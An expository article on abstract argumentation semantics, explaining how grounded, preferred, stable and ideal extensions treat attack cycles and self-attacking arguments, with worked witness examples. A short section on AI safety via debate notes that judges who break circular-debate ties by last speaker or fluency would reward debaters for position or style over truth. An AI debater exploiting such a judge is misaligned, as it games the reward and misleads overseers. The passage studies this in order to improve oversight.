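# Attack cycles and self-attacking arguments: how argumentation semantics handle them, and how to score circular AI debates

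## Arguments, attacks and the standard rules of acceptance

Abstract argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence and logic. It studies which arguments in a dispute a reasonable person could accept together, given only a record of which argument attacks which. The dispute is represented as a graph whose nodes are arguments and whose arrows are attacks. A *semantics* is a rule for deciding from the graph which arguments to accept. The best-known semantics agree as long as the arrows never form a closed loop, but they can give different answers when attacks run in a circle or an argument attacks itself. Logicians were the first to study these cases, which have gained practical importance since researchers proposed supervising powerful AI systems by having them debate each other in front of a judge.

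### A chain of three arguments

Dung (1995) set out the standard form of the theory in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. (In nonmonotonic reasoning, new information can force a person to give up an earlier conclusion.) An *argumentation framework* consists of a set of arguments and a relation that lists which argument attacks which. Nothing else about the arguments is part of the framework, including what they are about. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, call the theory a calculus of conflict and warn against mistaking it for a complete account of arguing. Someone still has to construct the arguments and find the attacks beforehand, and translate the accepted arguments into accepted conclusions afterwards.

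Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, gives an example with three arguments. Argument c is that Tweety flies, because Tweety is a bird. Argument b, which attacks c, is that Tweety does not fly, because Tweety is a penguin. Argument a, which attacks b, is that the observation that Tweety is a penguin is unreliable.

We accept a because nothing attacks it, and we reject b because a attacks it. We then accept c because its only attacker, b, has been rejected. The accepted set is {a, c}, and a is said to *reinstate* c. Accepting all three arguments would ignore the conflicts between them, and accepting none seems too cautious, at least about a, which has no attackers.

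### From defence to extensions

To do this for any graph, Dung needs two ideas. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member. A set *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. Every set, even the empty one, therefore defends an argument that has no attackers. A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

The chain has eight subsets, and five of them are conflict-free: ∅, {a}, {b}, {c} and {a, c}. Two of these are not admissible, because {b} does not attack a, which attacks b, and {c} does not attack b, which attacks c. The admissible sets are therefore ∅, {a} and {a, c}. Admissibility is a fairly weak test. It checks only that a position can be defended against attacks, and the empty set passes it in every framework.

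Each semantics selects the sets of arguments that a reasoner may accept together, called its *extensions*. A *complete extension* is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. In the chain, ∅ defends a but leaves it out, and {a} defends c but leaves it out, so only {a, c} is complete. Dung associates complete extensions with a confident reasoner who believes everything he can defend.

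The *grounded extension* is the smallest complete extension. Dung obtains it from a function F that takes a set of arguments and returns all the arguments which that set defends. Start with nothing and apply F until the result stops changing:

- F(∅) = {a}
- F({a}) = {a, c}
- F({a, c}) = {a, c}

Adding arguments to a set never reduces what it defends, so the process never removes an argument. Every argumentation framework has exactly one grounded extension, and every complete extension contains it.

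A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. Every framework has at least one, because the empty set is always admissible and every admissible set is contained in a preferred extension. A *stable extension* is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Every stable extension is preferred, but some preferred extensions are not stable, and some frameworks with an odd cycle (a closed chain with an odd number of attacks) have no stable extension.

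The *range* of a set is the set plus every argument it attacks. In the chain, the range of {a} is {a, b}, and the range of {a, c} is the whole framework. A stable extension is therefore a conflict-free set whose range is the whole framework.

The same information can be expressed with three labels. An argument is *in* if all its attackers are out, *out* if at least one attacker is in, and *undecided* otherwise. Baroni and colleagues report that the labellings that meet these conditions correspond one to one to the complete extensions. Labels are often easier to work with than sets because they show why an argument isn't accepted. An argument that is out has an accepted attacker, while an undecided argument has no accepted attacker but at least one undecided one.

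### What changes when two arguments attack each other

Adding a fourth argument, d, so that c and d attack each other gives a framework that Baroni and colleagues use as one of their running examples. The step-by-step procedure starts as before, with a in and b out. It then stalls because the statuses of c and d depend on each other.

| Semantics | What it returns | Chain of three | Chain plus d |
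|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | admissible sets that contain all they defend | {a, c} | {a}, {a, c}, {a, d} |
| Grounded | the smallest complete extension | {a, c} | {a} |
| Preferred | the largest admissible sets | {a, c} | {a, c}, {a, d} |
| Stable | conflict-free sets that attack everything outside | {a, c} | {a, c}, {a, d} |

The grounded extension abstains on c and d. The preferred and stable extensions pick a side, once each way.

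An argument is *justified*, or skeptically accepted, if it belongs to every extension that the chosen semantics returns. It is *accepted in some extension*, or credulously accepted, if it belongs to at least one, which is a much weaker status. Under preferred semantics, which returns two extensions here, a is justified, c and d are each accepted in some extension, and b belongs to neither extension. A reasoner should not believe every argument that is accepted in some extension, since c and d both have that status and attack each other.

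If a semantics returns no extension, every argument trivially belongs to all of its extensions and so counts as "justified", including arguments that contradict one another. Baroni and colleagues therefore apply both notions only where at least one extension exists. Of the four semantics in the table, only stable semantics needs this restriction.

Under grounded semantics the two statuses coincide because there is only one extension, which is convenient for anyone who wants a single answer to mark against. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of twelve reasoning tasks for language models, in which a program computes the correct status of each argument. Eleven of the tasks use grounded semantics. The team also used the program's marks as a training reward.

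An argumentation framework is well-founded if it has no endless sequence of arguments in which each is attacked by the next. Dung proved that every well-founded framework has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. In a finite framework, an endless sequence must repeat an argument, so a finite framework is well-founded exactly when it has no attack cycles. If these four semantics give different results for a finite framework, it must therefore contain a cycle.

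The converse does not hold, as Dung's opening example shows. Two people from countries at war argue over who is blocking negotiations. The first blames the other government for not recognising his. The second replies that the first speaker's government does not recognise his either. These two arguments attack each other, so neither speaker can claim victory yet. Then the first speaker adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would excuse his own side's refusal. This third argument attacks the reply, and nothing attacks it. Dung sums up the principle with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". In formal terms, F(∅) contains the third argument, the next application of F adds the first, and all four semantics return the same pair. The cycle is still in the graph, but an attack from outside has settled it.

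### Three ways to attack an argument

The graph records that one argument attacks another, but not why. The reason matters for cycles, because some kinds of attack produce an attack in return and others mostly don't. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, by Modgil and Prakken, gives the usual classification. ASPIC+ builds arguments from premises and inference rules, then passes them to a framework of Dung's kind. Some of its rules are deductive, so true premises guarantee the conclusion. Others are *defeasible*, meaning that the premises create only a presumption, as in "witnesses usually speak the truth".

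In their example, we believe that John was in Holland Park one morning and conclude that he was in London. Jan then tells us that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. If "John was in Holland Park" is simply a premise of our argument, Jan's report *undermines* the argument, meaning it attacks a premise.

We can support the premise by adding that we saw John while jogging in the park and that our senses are usually accurate. "John was in Holland Park" is now the conclusion of a defeasible step, and Jan's report *rebuts* it by supporting the opposite conclusion.

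Finally, we learn that John is a suspect in a robbery in Holland Park that morning and that Jan is his friend, so Jan has a reason to lie. This *undercuts* the argument from Jan's report by attacking the step from "Jan says John was in Amsterdam" to "John was in Amsterdam". It doesn't show that John was not in Amsterdam, only that Jan's word is no longer a ground for thinking he was.

Rebuttals tend to be mutual because negation is symmetrical. If two arguments reach contradictory conclusions by defeasible steps, each rebuts the other, as our sighting of John and Jan's report do. Undercuts lack this symmetry. The undercutting argument concludes that the rule about witnesses does not apply to Jan, while its target concludes something about where John is. John's being in Amsterdam would not contradict anything in the case against Jan's honesty, so the target does not attack the undercutting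 argument in return. Undercuts can still form a loop, for instance when two witnesses each testify that the other is lying, but each attack then needs its own grounds.

A rebuttal can be one-way for either of two reasons. First, ASPIC+ does not allow attacks on a deductive step or its conclusion, so an argument whose last step is deductive can rebut a defeasible one without being rebutted in return. Second, preferences can remove one of the two attacks. The final graph keeps a rebuttal or an undermining attack only if its target is not stronger than the attacker, but it keeps undercuts regardless of strength. In the Tweety example, arguments b and c have contradictory conclusions, but the final graph has an arrow only from b to c. Penguins are a special class of birds, and a preference for the more specific information removes the arrow from c to b.

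So a two-argument cycle comes cheaply. Any flat contradiction between defeasible arguments of equal strength will produce one.

### Attack cycles and circular reasoning

A cycle of attacks is different from circular reasoning, in which a claim supports itself, as in "The witness is honest, because she told us so, and honest people tell the truth." That argument is flawed because its support assumes its conclusion. In a cycle of attacks, the arguments attack one another, but each may be reasonable on its own. For example, our sighting of John is a decent reason to think he was in the park, and Jan's report is a decent reason to think he wasn't.

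In ASPIC+, circular support cannot be confused with an attack cycle. Modgil and Prakken define an argument as a finite tree of inferences that starts from premises in a given stock of information. A claim supported only by itself has no such premise, so it is not an argument and does not appear in the graph, where arrows represent only attacks.

Self-defence does resemble self-support in one way. In the four-argument framework, c attacks d and so helps to defend itself against d, which admissibility permits. Prakken thinks that an argument should not be able to reinstate itself, and for this reason builds the grounded extension up from the empty set. Baroni and colleagues make the restriction exact by defining a *strongly admissible* set, in which other members must defend each argument, and their own defence must trace back to arguments without attackers. The set {a, c} is admissible but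 not strongly admissible, because c is its only member that attacks d. The grounded extension is always the largest strongly admissible set. Still, self-defence is less of a fault than self-support, if it is a fault at all, because c's attack on d does not supply a reason for c's own conclusion, which has to come from c's premises.

### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making statements, and a judge decides who has won. The verdict also serves as reward. In the formal version in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), the game is zero-sum and the judge gives the greater share of the reward to the debater with the stronger answer. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI system. In *Debate Helps Weak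 Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal have a small model label a larger model's answers as correct or incorrect after hearing a critic. They distinguish such judged debates from group discussions among models that end in a vote.

One instruction that *AI safety via debate* offers judges is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". That may be enough when one debater clearly has the last word. It gives no guidance when each debater's case rests on discrediting the other's and every reply leads back to a point that the opponent has already attacked. If the number of turns is fixed, the final statement goes unattacked only because the other side has no turns left. If the judge breaks such ties by favouring the last speaker or the more fluent one, the reward will favour speaking last or fluently, whether or not the speaker's claims are true.

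The human debate experiments in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) asked judges for probabilities instead of just a verdict, so that a confusing or undecidable debate could end in low confidence. This doesn't define which exchanges count as unresolved, and two judges who read the same circular transcript may well disagree about that. An argumentation semantics would determine which exchanges are unresolved by a rule fixed in advance, once someone has turned the transcript into a graph and chosen which semantics to use.

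## Mutual rebuttal, longer even cycles and the ideal extension

The smallest even cycle is a pair of arguments that attack each other. Pigozzi's *Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation* gives a stock example about Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Argument a is that Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker. Argument b is that he is not a pacifist because he is a Republican. Both arguments are defeasible, and each rebuts the other.

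An *even cycle* is a closed chain with an even number of attacks. Even cycles leave a reasoner with too many defensible positions.

### The two-cycle and the four-cycle

In the Nixon example both arguments have an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. The conflict-free sets are ∅, {a} and {b}, and all three are admissible because each argument attacks its attacker. The preferred extensions are therefore {a} and {b}. Both are also stable, since each attacks the only argument outside it.

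In longer even cycles, no argument can defend itself, but the outcome is much the same. Suppose four witnesses testify about one another. Ann says Bob is unreliable, Bob says Carol is, Carol says Dan is, and Dan says Ann is. If a, b, c and d are the arguments from their testimony, then a attacks b, b attacks c, c attacks d, and d attacks a.

Again F(∅) = ∅, so the grounded extension is empty. The conflict-free sets are ∅, the four single arguments, {a, c} and {b, d}. The set {a} is not admissible, because d attacks a and a does not attack d. But c attacks d, and a attacks c's attacker b, so a and c defend each other. So do b and d. The preferred extensions are {a, c} and {b, d}, and both are stable. We can believe either Ann and Carol or Bob and Dan.

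The same reasoning works for a cycle of any length, as long as there are no other attacks. Each argument has one attacker, and only the argument two places back attacks that attacker. An admissible set that contains one argument must therefore also contain the argument two places back, and so on round the cycle. If the cycle is even, these steps return to the start after visiting every second argument. The visited arguments form one preferred extension, and the skipped arguments form the only other one. If the cycle is odd, the steps eventually reach every argument, so the set is not conflict-free.

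### Why even cycles give too many answers

A finite framework can have several preferred extensions only if it contains an even cycle. To see why, take two different preferred extensions, E and E′. Some member of one must attack a member of the other. Otherwise their union would be conflict-free and defend all its members, so it would be a larger admissible set than either.

If y in E′ attacks x in E, then some member of E attacks y, since E is admissible. Since E′ is also admissible, some member of E′ attacks that member of E, and so on without end. The framework is finite, so this backward walk eventually repeats an argument. The walk alternates between E and E′, and no argument on it belongs to both, because such an argument would have an attacker in its own set. The loop therefore has an even number of attacks.

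Every finite framework without an odd cycle has a stable extension, even if it contains even cycles. This follows from Richardson's theorem in graph theory, which Zhang and Liu (2026) recall in *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree*. They also generalise an older condition of Dung's under which every preferred extension is stable. Dung calls an argument x *controversial* with respect to y if x can reach y both by an even number of attacks, which makes it an indirect defender of y, and by an odd number, which makes it an indirect attacker. Preferred and stable semantics agree if there is no endless sequence of arguments in which each is controversial with respect to the one before. In a finite framework, such a sequence would have to repeat an argument. Joining the paths between its members into a closed chain, with an odd path for one step and even paths for the rest, would then produce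 an odd cycle. So if a finite framework has no odd cycles, its preferred and stable extensions are the same.

The number of preferred extensions can grow quickly. Ten separate two-cycles give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them, one for each way of choosing one argument from each cycle. The grounded extension is still unique, but it contains none of the twenty arguments.

### Three ways to read off a verdict

When two extensions are opposed, one way to report a result is to accept only the arguments that belong to every extension. The plain two-cycle and four-cycle have no such arguments, so the result is that nothing has been settled.

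Another option is to accept every argument that belongs to at least one extension. In both cycles this means accepting all the arguments, so it doesn't favour either side.

The remaining option is to pick one of the extensions, which is the only way to get a winner. Caminada and Pigozzi, in *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation*, call this "an arbitrary choice" in the case of the two-cycle. The graph is symmetric, so swapping the names a and b leaves it unchanged, and any feature that counted in favour of a would count equally in favour of b. Moving every name in the four-cycle one place along also leaves the graph unchanged, but turns {a, c} into {b, d}. A rule based only on the attacks therefore can't favour one extension over the other. Choosing between them requires other information, such as which argument came first or which has the more convincing speaker.

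Real disputes may seldom be so evenly matched. If a person's religion is a better guide to pacifism than his party, for example, we have a reason to prefer a, and that reason belongs in the graph. It could be a preference, which in ASPIC+ would remove the arrow from b to a, or a further argument that attacks b. Either way, the conflict is settled before anyone has to choose between extensions. Someone who must act at once may still have to choose without a reason. That can be sensible, but it gives nobody grounds for believing the argument they chose.

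The symmetry argument applies only to bare cycles. When other attacks involve arguments in the cycle, the two sides may no longer be interchangeable, and a cautious rule might then accept an argument that the grounded extension leaves out.

### The ideal extension and the meeting procedure

Dung, Mancarella and Toni (2007) proposed such a rule in *Computing ideal sceptical argumentation*. An admissible set is *ideal* if every preferred extension contains it, and the *ideal extension* is the largest ideal set. Dvorák, Dunne and Woltran explain informally in *Parametric Properties of Ideal Semantics* that an argument must belong to an admissible set whose members are all justified under preferred semantics, not just be justified itself. They argue that the same construction makes sense for other semantics. Applying it to semi-stable extensions, which are the complete extensions with the largest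 range, gives eager semantics.

Caminada and Pigozzi arrive at the same idea by asking how a group can combine its members' judgments. Each member has labelled the arguments in, out or undecided, and the group wants a joint position that no member would have to go against their own beliefs to defend.

A majority vote on each argument can produce an inconsistent result here. In Caminada and Pigozzi's example, three politicians agree that a bank should be rescued if and only if its survival is critical and the law allows them to nationalise it. One thinks the bank is critical but the law forbids the rescue. Another thinks the law allows the rescue but the bank is not critical. The third thinks both conditions hold. Each politician's view is consistent, but majorities hold that the bank is critical, that the rescue is legal, and that there should be no rescue.

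Their alternative is a meeting in two phases. In the first, the chair goes through the arguments one by one. If all participants label an argument in, the group provisionally labels it in. If all label it out, the group labels it out. Otherwise the group leaves it undecided.

In the second phase, the chair checks whether each remaining in or out label still meets the conditions for that label. If one doesn't, the group withdraws it and the argument becomes undecided. This can remove the support for another label, so the chair repeats the check until every remaining label passes. For instance, if the participants all accept an argument but disagree about what defends it, the group ends up abstaining.

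If the meeting has one participant for each preferred extension, the arguments still labelled in at the end are the ideal extension.

The order of the withdrawals makes no difference. If an argument labelled in has an attacker that isn't labelled out, changing other labels to undecided can't make that attacker out. Likewise, if an argument labelled out has no attacker labelled in, changing other labels to undecided can't give it one. A label that fails the test therefore keeps failing it until the group withdraws that label. For the same reason, the chair never withdraws too many labels. Caminada and Pigozzi prove that the meeting always ends with the largest defensible position that goes no further than any participant's own.

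### Why there is only one, and why it contains the grounded extension

Preferred semantics can return several extensions because two admissible sets may conflict, but there is only one maximal ideal set because ideal sets can't conflict. Let S and T be ideal sets and let E be any preferred extension. E contains both S and T, so it contains their union, and the union is conflict-free because E is. The union also defends all its members, because S defends the members of S and T defends those of T. It is therefore admissible, and every preferred extension contains it, so it is ideal. If S and T are both maximal, each must equal their union, so they are the same set.

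The grounded extension is an ideal set because it is admissible and every preferred extension contains it. Every complete extension contains the grounded extension, and every preferred extension is complete, because an admissible set that left out an argument it defends could add that argument and stay admissible. The ideal extension therefore contains the grounded extension, so moving from grounded to ideal semantics keeps every argument already accepted and may add more.

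Another description of the ideal extension makes the possible gain easier to see. *A labelling approach for ideal and stage semantics* describes it as the largest admissible set that no admissible set attacks. This rests on a result that Dunne (2008) proves briefly in *The Computational Complexity of Ideal Semantics*, that an admissible set S is ideal exactly when none of its attackers belongs to any admissible set.

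If some attacker of S belongs to an admissible set, then some preferred extension contains that attacker. That extension can't also contain S, so S isn't ideal. Now suppose that no attacker of S belongs to an admissible set, and let R be any preferred extension. R is admissible, so none of its members attacks S. S can't attack R either, because R would have to defend itself by attacking S. So S and R together form an admissible set. Since no admissible set strictly contains R, R must already contain S.

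Under ideal semantics, you may accept a position in a debate if you can defend it and no one can defend any objection to it.

### A case where grounded and ideal semantics differ

Ann testifies that Bob is unreliable. Bob testifies that neither he nor Ann is reliable. Ann's testimony gives argument a, and Bob's gives argument b. The two arguments attack each other, and b also attacks itself.

Both arguments have attackers, so the grounded extension is empty, as in the plain two-cycle. But {b} is no longer conflict-free, which leaves only ∅ and {a}. The set {a} is admissible because a attacks b, its only attacker. So {a} is the only preferred extension and also the ideal extension. Ideal semantics accepts Ann's testimony and rejects Bob's.

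Here the graph contains a reason to favour a over b, because b attacks itself. Accepting b would mean accepting an argument together with its attacker. The two arguments are also no longer interchangeable, since swapping them would move the self-attack to a.

Still, this verdict is open to challenge. Only a defends itself against b, and Prakken's view that an argument should not reinstate itself would rule that out. Defenders of the ideal extension can reply that nobody could consistently maintain b, but an objection can cast doubt on an argument without being acceptable itself. Labelling both arguments undecided is also a complete labelling, since b then has no accepted attacker and a has an attacker that is not rejected.

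The disagreement comes from who attends the meeting. If we invite one participant for every complete extension, one of them accepts only the grounded extension. The group can't accept more than that participant does, so the meeting ends with the grounded extension. Under ideal semantics, we invite only participants who accept as much as they can defend. In Ann and Bob's case there is only one such participant, who accepts a.

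Caminada and Pigozzi discuss this same graph when they ask how permissive a group can reasonably be. Suppose all the participants are undecided about both arguments. A very permissive rule might select the largest defensible positions that don't contradict anyone, and the group would then accept a. They reject this rule because nothing in the participants' opinions justifies the result. Their point doesn't refute ideal semantics, which is based on the graph and not on a particular group's opinions, but it does mean that ideal semantics is the wrong tool for summarising what a real and more cautious panel thinks.

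### Finding the ideal extension

Going through all the preferred extensions would be slow, since there can be so many of them. Dunne's result allows a shorter route:

1. For each argument, ask whether it belongs to any admissible set.
2. Make a shortlist of the arguments that do, keeping only those whose attackers all don't.
3. Remove any argument that the shortlist doesn't defend, and repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

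The shortlist is conflict-free from the start, because no argument in an admissible set attacks anything on it. After the removals it also defends all its members, so it is admissible. It is ideal because none of its attackers belongs to an admissible set. It is also the largest ideal set, because every member of an ideal set is on the shortlist and stays there after the removals.

The problem in step 1 is NP-complete. We can check a proposed admissible set quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. Still, we need to ask only one such question per argument, and no question depends on the answer to another. Deciding whether an argument belongs to every preferred extension is harder, because for every admissible set that lacks the argument, we would have to show that a larger admissible set exists. Dunne concludes that, on the usual assumptions of complexity theory, finding the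 whole ideal extension is easier than deciding whether a single argument belongs to every preferred extension, even though the ideal extension is the stricter standard.

The table applies the procedure to the cycles discussed so far and to a plain three-cycle, in which a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a.

| Framework | Arguments in some admissible set | Grounded | Preferred | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
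| Two-cycle | a, b | ∅ | {a}, {b} | ∅ |
| Four-cycle | a, b, c, d | ∅ | {a, c}, {b, d} | ∅ |
| Two-cycle where b attacks itself | a | ∅ | {a} | {a} |
| Three-cycle | none | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |

### Cycles that ideal semantics leaves undecided

Ideal semantics doesn't settle a plain two-cycle. Each argument in the Nixon example has a defensible attacker, so neither can be in the ideal extension. The same is true of all four witnesses in the four-cycle.

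Caminada and Pigozzi also define a more permissive rule, under which the group provisionally accepts an argument if at least one participant accepts it and nobody rejects it. In the two-cycle, one participant accepts a and rejects b, while the other does the opposite. Each argument has someone who rejects it, so the group abstains even when unanimity isn't required.

A plain three-cycle also comes out undecided, but in this case no argument can be defended. Suppose Ann says that Bob is unreliable, Bob says that Carol is, and Carol says that Ann is. If we believe Ann, we must distrust Bob. That removes the objection to Carol, whose testimony then counts against Ann. The same thing happens whichever witness we start with, so the only admissible set is the empty one. The ideal extension is therefore empty, as it is for the two-cycle, where each side does have a position it could defend.

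## Odd cycles and the loss of stable extensions

If Ann calls Bob unreliable, Bob calls Carol unreliable, and Carol calls Ann unreliable, their statements form an odd cycle. The only defensible position is to accept none of the statements, but stable semantics rules out even that, so it returns no extension. The shortest odd cycle is a single argument that attacks itself.

### Why the labels cannot alternate

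Let a, b and c be the arguments from the three testimonies, so that a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a. Any two of them conflict, so the only conflict-free sets are ∅, {a}, {b} and {c}. A stable extension must attack every argument outside it. The empty set attacks nothing, {a} does not attack c, {b} does not attack a, and {c} does not attack b, so none of these sets is stable.

Labels can be used to prove that a plain cycle of any odd length has no stable extension. A stable extension leaves nothing undecided, so each argument is either in or out. Each argument in a plain cycle has one attacker and is in exactly when that attacker is out, so the labels have to alternate round the cycle, which is possible only if its length is even. Suppose a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a. If a is in, then b is out and c is in, so a must be out. If we start with a out, the same steps force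 a to be in.

Requiring only admissibility doesn't help, since the only admissible set in a plain odd cycle is the empty one. Baroni and Giacomin write in *A Recursive Approach to Argumentation* that each argument in the three-cycle "defeats its only possible defender". For example, accepting a requires accepting an argument that attacks c, and only b does, but a attacks b.

### How far the damage spreads

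A stable extension has to accept or reject every argument in the framework, so a framework with even one isolated odd cycle has no stable extension. The same is true in logic programming, where stable models correspond to stable extensions. Adamová and Šefránek (2011), in *Transfer of semantics from argumentation frameworks to logic programming*, describe a program with the rules "a if not b", "b if not c" and "c if not a", which has no stable model. Another of their programs has four rules that lead to the conclusions a and c. Adding the unrelated rule "e if not e" removes its only stable model, although grounded and preferred semantics still give a and c.

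The lack of stable extensions in some frameworks also limits attempts to rank sets of arguments from most to least plausible. *Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2025) uses the three-cycle to show that no ranking can put only stable extensions at the top for every framework, because some set must rank highest even when no set is stable.

Dung argues that a framework without stable extensions need not be badly built, using an example from game theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern studied games in which players form coalitions and divide wealth. One division dominates another if some coalition could secure more for each of its members by switching to it. They defined a solution as a set of divisions in which no member dominates another and the members together dominate every division outside the set. If we treat domination as attack, a solution is exactly a stable extension.

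Von Neumann and Morgenstern believed that every such game had a solution. Twenty years later Lucas constructed a ten-person game without one, and Shubik pointed out that games like it model meaningful economic systems. Dung concludes that stable extensions don't capture the meaning of every sensible framework. He offers preferred extensions, which always exist, as an alternative kind of solution.

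### Odd cycles that do no harm

Many frameworks with odd cycles have stable extensions. Suppose that Dora, whom nobody accuses, also testifies that Ann is unreliable. Her argument d attacks a. We accept d and reject a, which lets us accept b and reject c. The set {b, d} is stable and is also the grounded extension.

Suppose a, b and c are rival answers to the question of who wrote an anonymous letter. Each answer rebuts the other two, so there are six attacks, which include an odd cycle from a to b to c and back to a. The sets {a}, {b} and {c} are still stable, because each answer attacks both of the others, so we can choose any one of the three without contradiction. Disputes of this kind are common, because rebuttals tend to be mutual.

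A single counterattack can give an odd cycle a stable extension. If Bob responds to Ann by calling her unreliable too, b attacks both a and c, so {b} is a stable extension.

Whether an odd cycle keeps a preferred extension from being stable can also depend on which arguments we accept outside the cycle. In an example from Baroni and colleagues, a and b attack each other, b also attacks c, and there is a three-cycle where c attacks d, d attacks e and e attacks c. If we accept b, then c is out, d is in and e is out, so {b, d} is stable. If we accept a, no accepted argument attacks the three-cycle, so {a} is preferred but not stable.

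Stable semantics therefore justifies b here, while preferred semantics leaves the choice open. Nothing in the three-cycle attacks a or b, so it gives us no evidence about either. Argument b is justified only because rejecting it would leave the cycle unsettled. If the three-cycle were a four-cycle, a and b would each belong to some stable extension, and neither would be justified. This is a good reason not to use stable semantics to break ties.

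### Conditions that guarantee a stable extension

Richardson's theorem, from 1953, guarantees that every finite framework without odd cycles has a stable extension. Dung's condition extends this guarantee to some infinite frameworks. It forbids infinite sequences of arguments in which each is controversial with respect to the one before, and he calls the frameworks that meet it *limited controversial*.

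In a finite framework, the absence of odd cycles is both sufficient and necessary for Dung's condition. An argument on an odd cycle can reach itself by an odd number of attacks, going round once, or by an even number, going round twice. It is therefore controversial with respect to itself, and repeating it forever gives the kind of endless sequence that the condition rules out.

An infinite framework can have no cycles and still lack a stable extension. Suppose the arguments are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each attacks all those with lower numbers. If a stable extension contained argument n, it could contain no later argument, since all of them attack n. But only later arguments attack n + 1, so nothing in the extension would attack it, as stability requires. Dung's condition correctly excludes this framework, because argument 3 attacks 1 directly and also attacks 2, which attacks 1,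 and the same pattern continues forever.

Zhang and Liu give a short proof of why parity matters. If a preferred extension E isn't stable, some arguments are left over, meaning that E neither contains nor attacks them. Each leftover argument has a leftover attacker, since otherwise E would defend it and already contain it. Dung's condition guarantees a leftover argument x with respect to which no leftover argument is controversial. We then collect x and every leftover argument that can reach x through leftover arguments by an even number of attacks.

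No member of this collection attacks another, because the attacker could then reach x by an odd number of attacks as well. The collection also defends its members. Any leftover argument that attacks a member is itself attacked by another leftover argument, which can reach x in two more attacks than the member and so belongs to the collection. E attacks any other attackers. Adding the collection to E therefore gives a larger admissible set, which is impossible because E is preferred. So no arguments are left over, and E is stable.

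In finite frameworks, both conditions forbid all odd cycles, including harmless ones. Zhang and Liu rule out fewer harmless cycles by counting mutual attacks. They prove that if every odd cycle in a finite framework has at least two mutual attacks, all the framework's preferred extensions are stable. This recovers a result that Duchet published in graph theory in 1980, and it covers the three rival answers, where every attack is mutual. Zhang and Liu also prove that a finite framework has a stable extension if and only if some admissible set attacks at least one argument on each odd cycle that has fewer than two mutual attacks. Baumann and Ulbricht had earlier proved a version in which the admissible set must attack at least one argument on every odd cycle.

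A stable extension can't contain every argument on a cycle, because neighbouring arguments conflict. It attacks every argument it leaves out, so it attacks at least one argument on every cycle. Conversely, if an admissible set attacks every dangerous cycle, deleting the set and everything it attacks leaves no dangerous cycles. The remaining arguments therefore have a stable extension, which combines with the original set to form a stable extension of the whole framework.

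| Framework | Odd cycle with at most one mutual attack? | Admissible set that attacks it | Stable extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain three-cycle | yes | none | none |
| Three-cycle with Dora's attack on a | yes | {d} | {b, d} |
| Three-cycle where b also attacks a | yes | {b} | {b} |
| Three rival answers | no | none needed | {a}, {b}, {c} |

The set has to be admissible, or the criterion would be useless. In the plain three-cycle, {a} would meet it by attacking b, even though {a} can't defend itself against c.

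Zhang and Liu acknowledge that the criterion still requires searching for an admissible set, but they also offer a sufficient test that needs no search. We can call an attack on an argument redundant if the argument has another attacker whose own attackers are a proper subset of the first attacker's. Any set that defends the argument against the second attacker then also defends it against the first. In Dora's case, c and d both attack a, b attacks c, and nothing attacks d, so the attack from c to a is redundant. Zhang and Liu prove that if a finite framework has no self-attacks, and every cycle without mutual attacks contains a redundant attack, then all its preferred extensions are stable. The test is useful because computer scientists believe that deciding in general whether preferred and stable semantics agree is even harder than solving NP-complete problems.

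### Three witnesses or four

Preferred semantics always returns an answer, but the answer can depend on whether a cycle is odd or even. The standard illustration is John Pollock's witness example, which Baroni and Giacomin adapt. In their version, the witnesses form a cycle, and each questions the reliability of the next. An argument φ1 relies on one witness's word, so whoever discredits that witness also attacks φ1. Another argument, φ2, doesn't depend on any witness, but φ1 and φ2 contradict each other.

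Suppose φ1 is the argument that the getaway car was red, because Ann says so, and φ2 is the argument that it was blue, because a passer-by says so. With three witnesses, Carol discredits Ann, so c attacks φ1. Accepting φ1 would require an accepted argument against c. Only b attacks c, and b belongs to no admissible set, so φ1 belongs to none either. Only φ1 attacks φ2, and φ2 attacks it back. So {φ2} is the only preferred extension, and we conclude that the car was blue.

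If we add Dan, so that Carol accuses Dan and Dan accuses Ann, the attack on φ1 now comes from d. If we believe Bob and Dan, we must reject φ1 and can accept φ2. If we believe Ann and Carol, c defeats d, and we can accept either colour.

| | Three witnesses | Four witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded extension | ∅ | ∅ |
| Preferred extensions | {φ2} | {a, c, φ1}, {a, c, φ2}, {b, d, φ2} |
| Ideal extension | {φ2} | ∅ |
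| Stable extensions | none | the three preferred ones |
| Status of φ2 under preferred semantics | justified | accepted in some extension |

Dan has told us nothing about the car, yet adding him to the cycle removes our conclusion about its colour. Adding a fifth witness would restore the conclusion, and adding a sixth would remove it again.

### Should the number of witnesses matter?

Baroni and Giacomin think the number of witnesses should be irrelevant. In both cases each witness has exactly one accuser, and there is no reason to prefer one accuser to another. Ann's credibility is therefore equally open in both, and so is anything that depends on her word. If φ1 is an open possibility, we shouldn't treat φ2 as established. They note that Pollock also found the different treatment of odd and even cycles puzzling.

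In another of their examples, every witness in the cycle attacks δ, and δ attacks φ. With four witnesses, we reject δ whichever pair we believe, so φ is justified. With three, preferred semantics accepts nothing, although every witness still contradicts δ. An odd cycle therefore makes us more confident than an even one in the car example, but less confident in this one.

In another example, the witness who accuses Ann and an outside argument φ attack each other. With three witnesses, {a, φ} is the only preferred extension, and it is stable. With four, no argument is justified. So whether the number of witnesses is odd or even can affect the verdict even when stable extensions exist.

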